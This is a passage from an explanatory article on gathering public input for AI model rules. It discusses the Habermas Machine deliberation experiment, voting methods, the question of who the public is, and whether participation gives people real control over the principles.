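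In a test on new responses, the core criteria ordered 76% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, and the full version 75%. But both predicted individuals' choices only a little more than 60% of the time. The similar scores don't show that the core version preserves minority preferences as well as the full version does, since the combined ranking may already have left those preferences out. Hitzig and colleagues offer the data for diagnosing models' behaviour, not as a new set of rules.

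### Can AI draft a compromise?

None of these projects let participants discuss their disagreements and revise their views. A Google DeepMind experiment came closer. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings and showed the group the winning statement. Members criticised it, and the system drafted a revision based on their criticisms. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to converge during the process.

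The researchers compared numerical representations of the texts to see whose views had shaped the statements. Successful statements respected the majority's position but also included points from dissenters. The voting rule didn't cause that inclusion. The system combined rankings with the Schulze method, which picks the statement that beats every other head to head, if there is one. In a group of five, three members who agree can therefore outvote the other two on any pair of drafts. Dissenters gain only if the drafts include their concerns, or if their criticisms lead to better drafts.

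For a model's common rules, the method could find wording that an anonymous vote would miss, such as a month's trial with the family in the father's case. But agreement on a statement is weaker evidence of fairness if dissenters gave way, and a longer discussion can't produce a compromise where none exists. OpenAI reports that one of the teams it funded to experiment with public input had this problem. Every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced results they strongly disagreed with.

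### Who is the public?

All these results depend on who the organisers invite. Dai discusses this question in *Who is the public?* (2026). The public could mean a product's users, the people who take part in studies and polls, or anyone who wants to report a problem.

The choice of whom to ask can reverse the answer. Dai describes polls presented at the workshop in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Users know the product, but polling only them leaves out people who avoid it or are harmed by others' use of it. Paid studies can reach these people, though Dai questions who takes part for up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. Open reporting can reveal harms that no researcher thought to ask about, but it overrepresents people with the time and confidence to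 complain.

Organisers can reply that they only need a public suited to each decision. A company choosing the default length of answers can reasonably ask its users. A rule on dangerous requests affects everyone a misused answer could harm, so users are the wrong group to ask. Huang and colleagues advise stating openly which public is relevant, and accept that theirs was American and could not represent anyone else. OpenAI raises the possibility of several defaults based on different value systems, which would help with tone or family advice but not with rules that must apply everywhere.

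Public input can also continue after a model's release. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a participatory process for continually revising the constitution of a sovereign model, one built to serve a particular country. People missing from one round could join the next. A state may also have a better claim than a company to speak for its citizens, though a national majority can override minorities as easily as a crowd of raters can.

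A better sample doesn't give the public any authority over the result. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes aligning a model with people's views from giving them collective control, which also depends on what decisions are open to them and how their input affects the outcome. In both companies' projects, the company or its partners set the questions, and the company could choose not to follow the answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers such projects, concludes that the industry has explored democratic methods but doesn't seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

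*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* calls for public institutions with the power to authorise the principles. As a smaller step, a company could say before a survey which questions are open and how it will weigh small groups. It could also promise to adopt any proposal that passes a set threshold or publish its reasons for refusing. Participants would then know, before answering, how much influence their answers could have.
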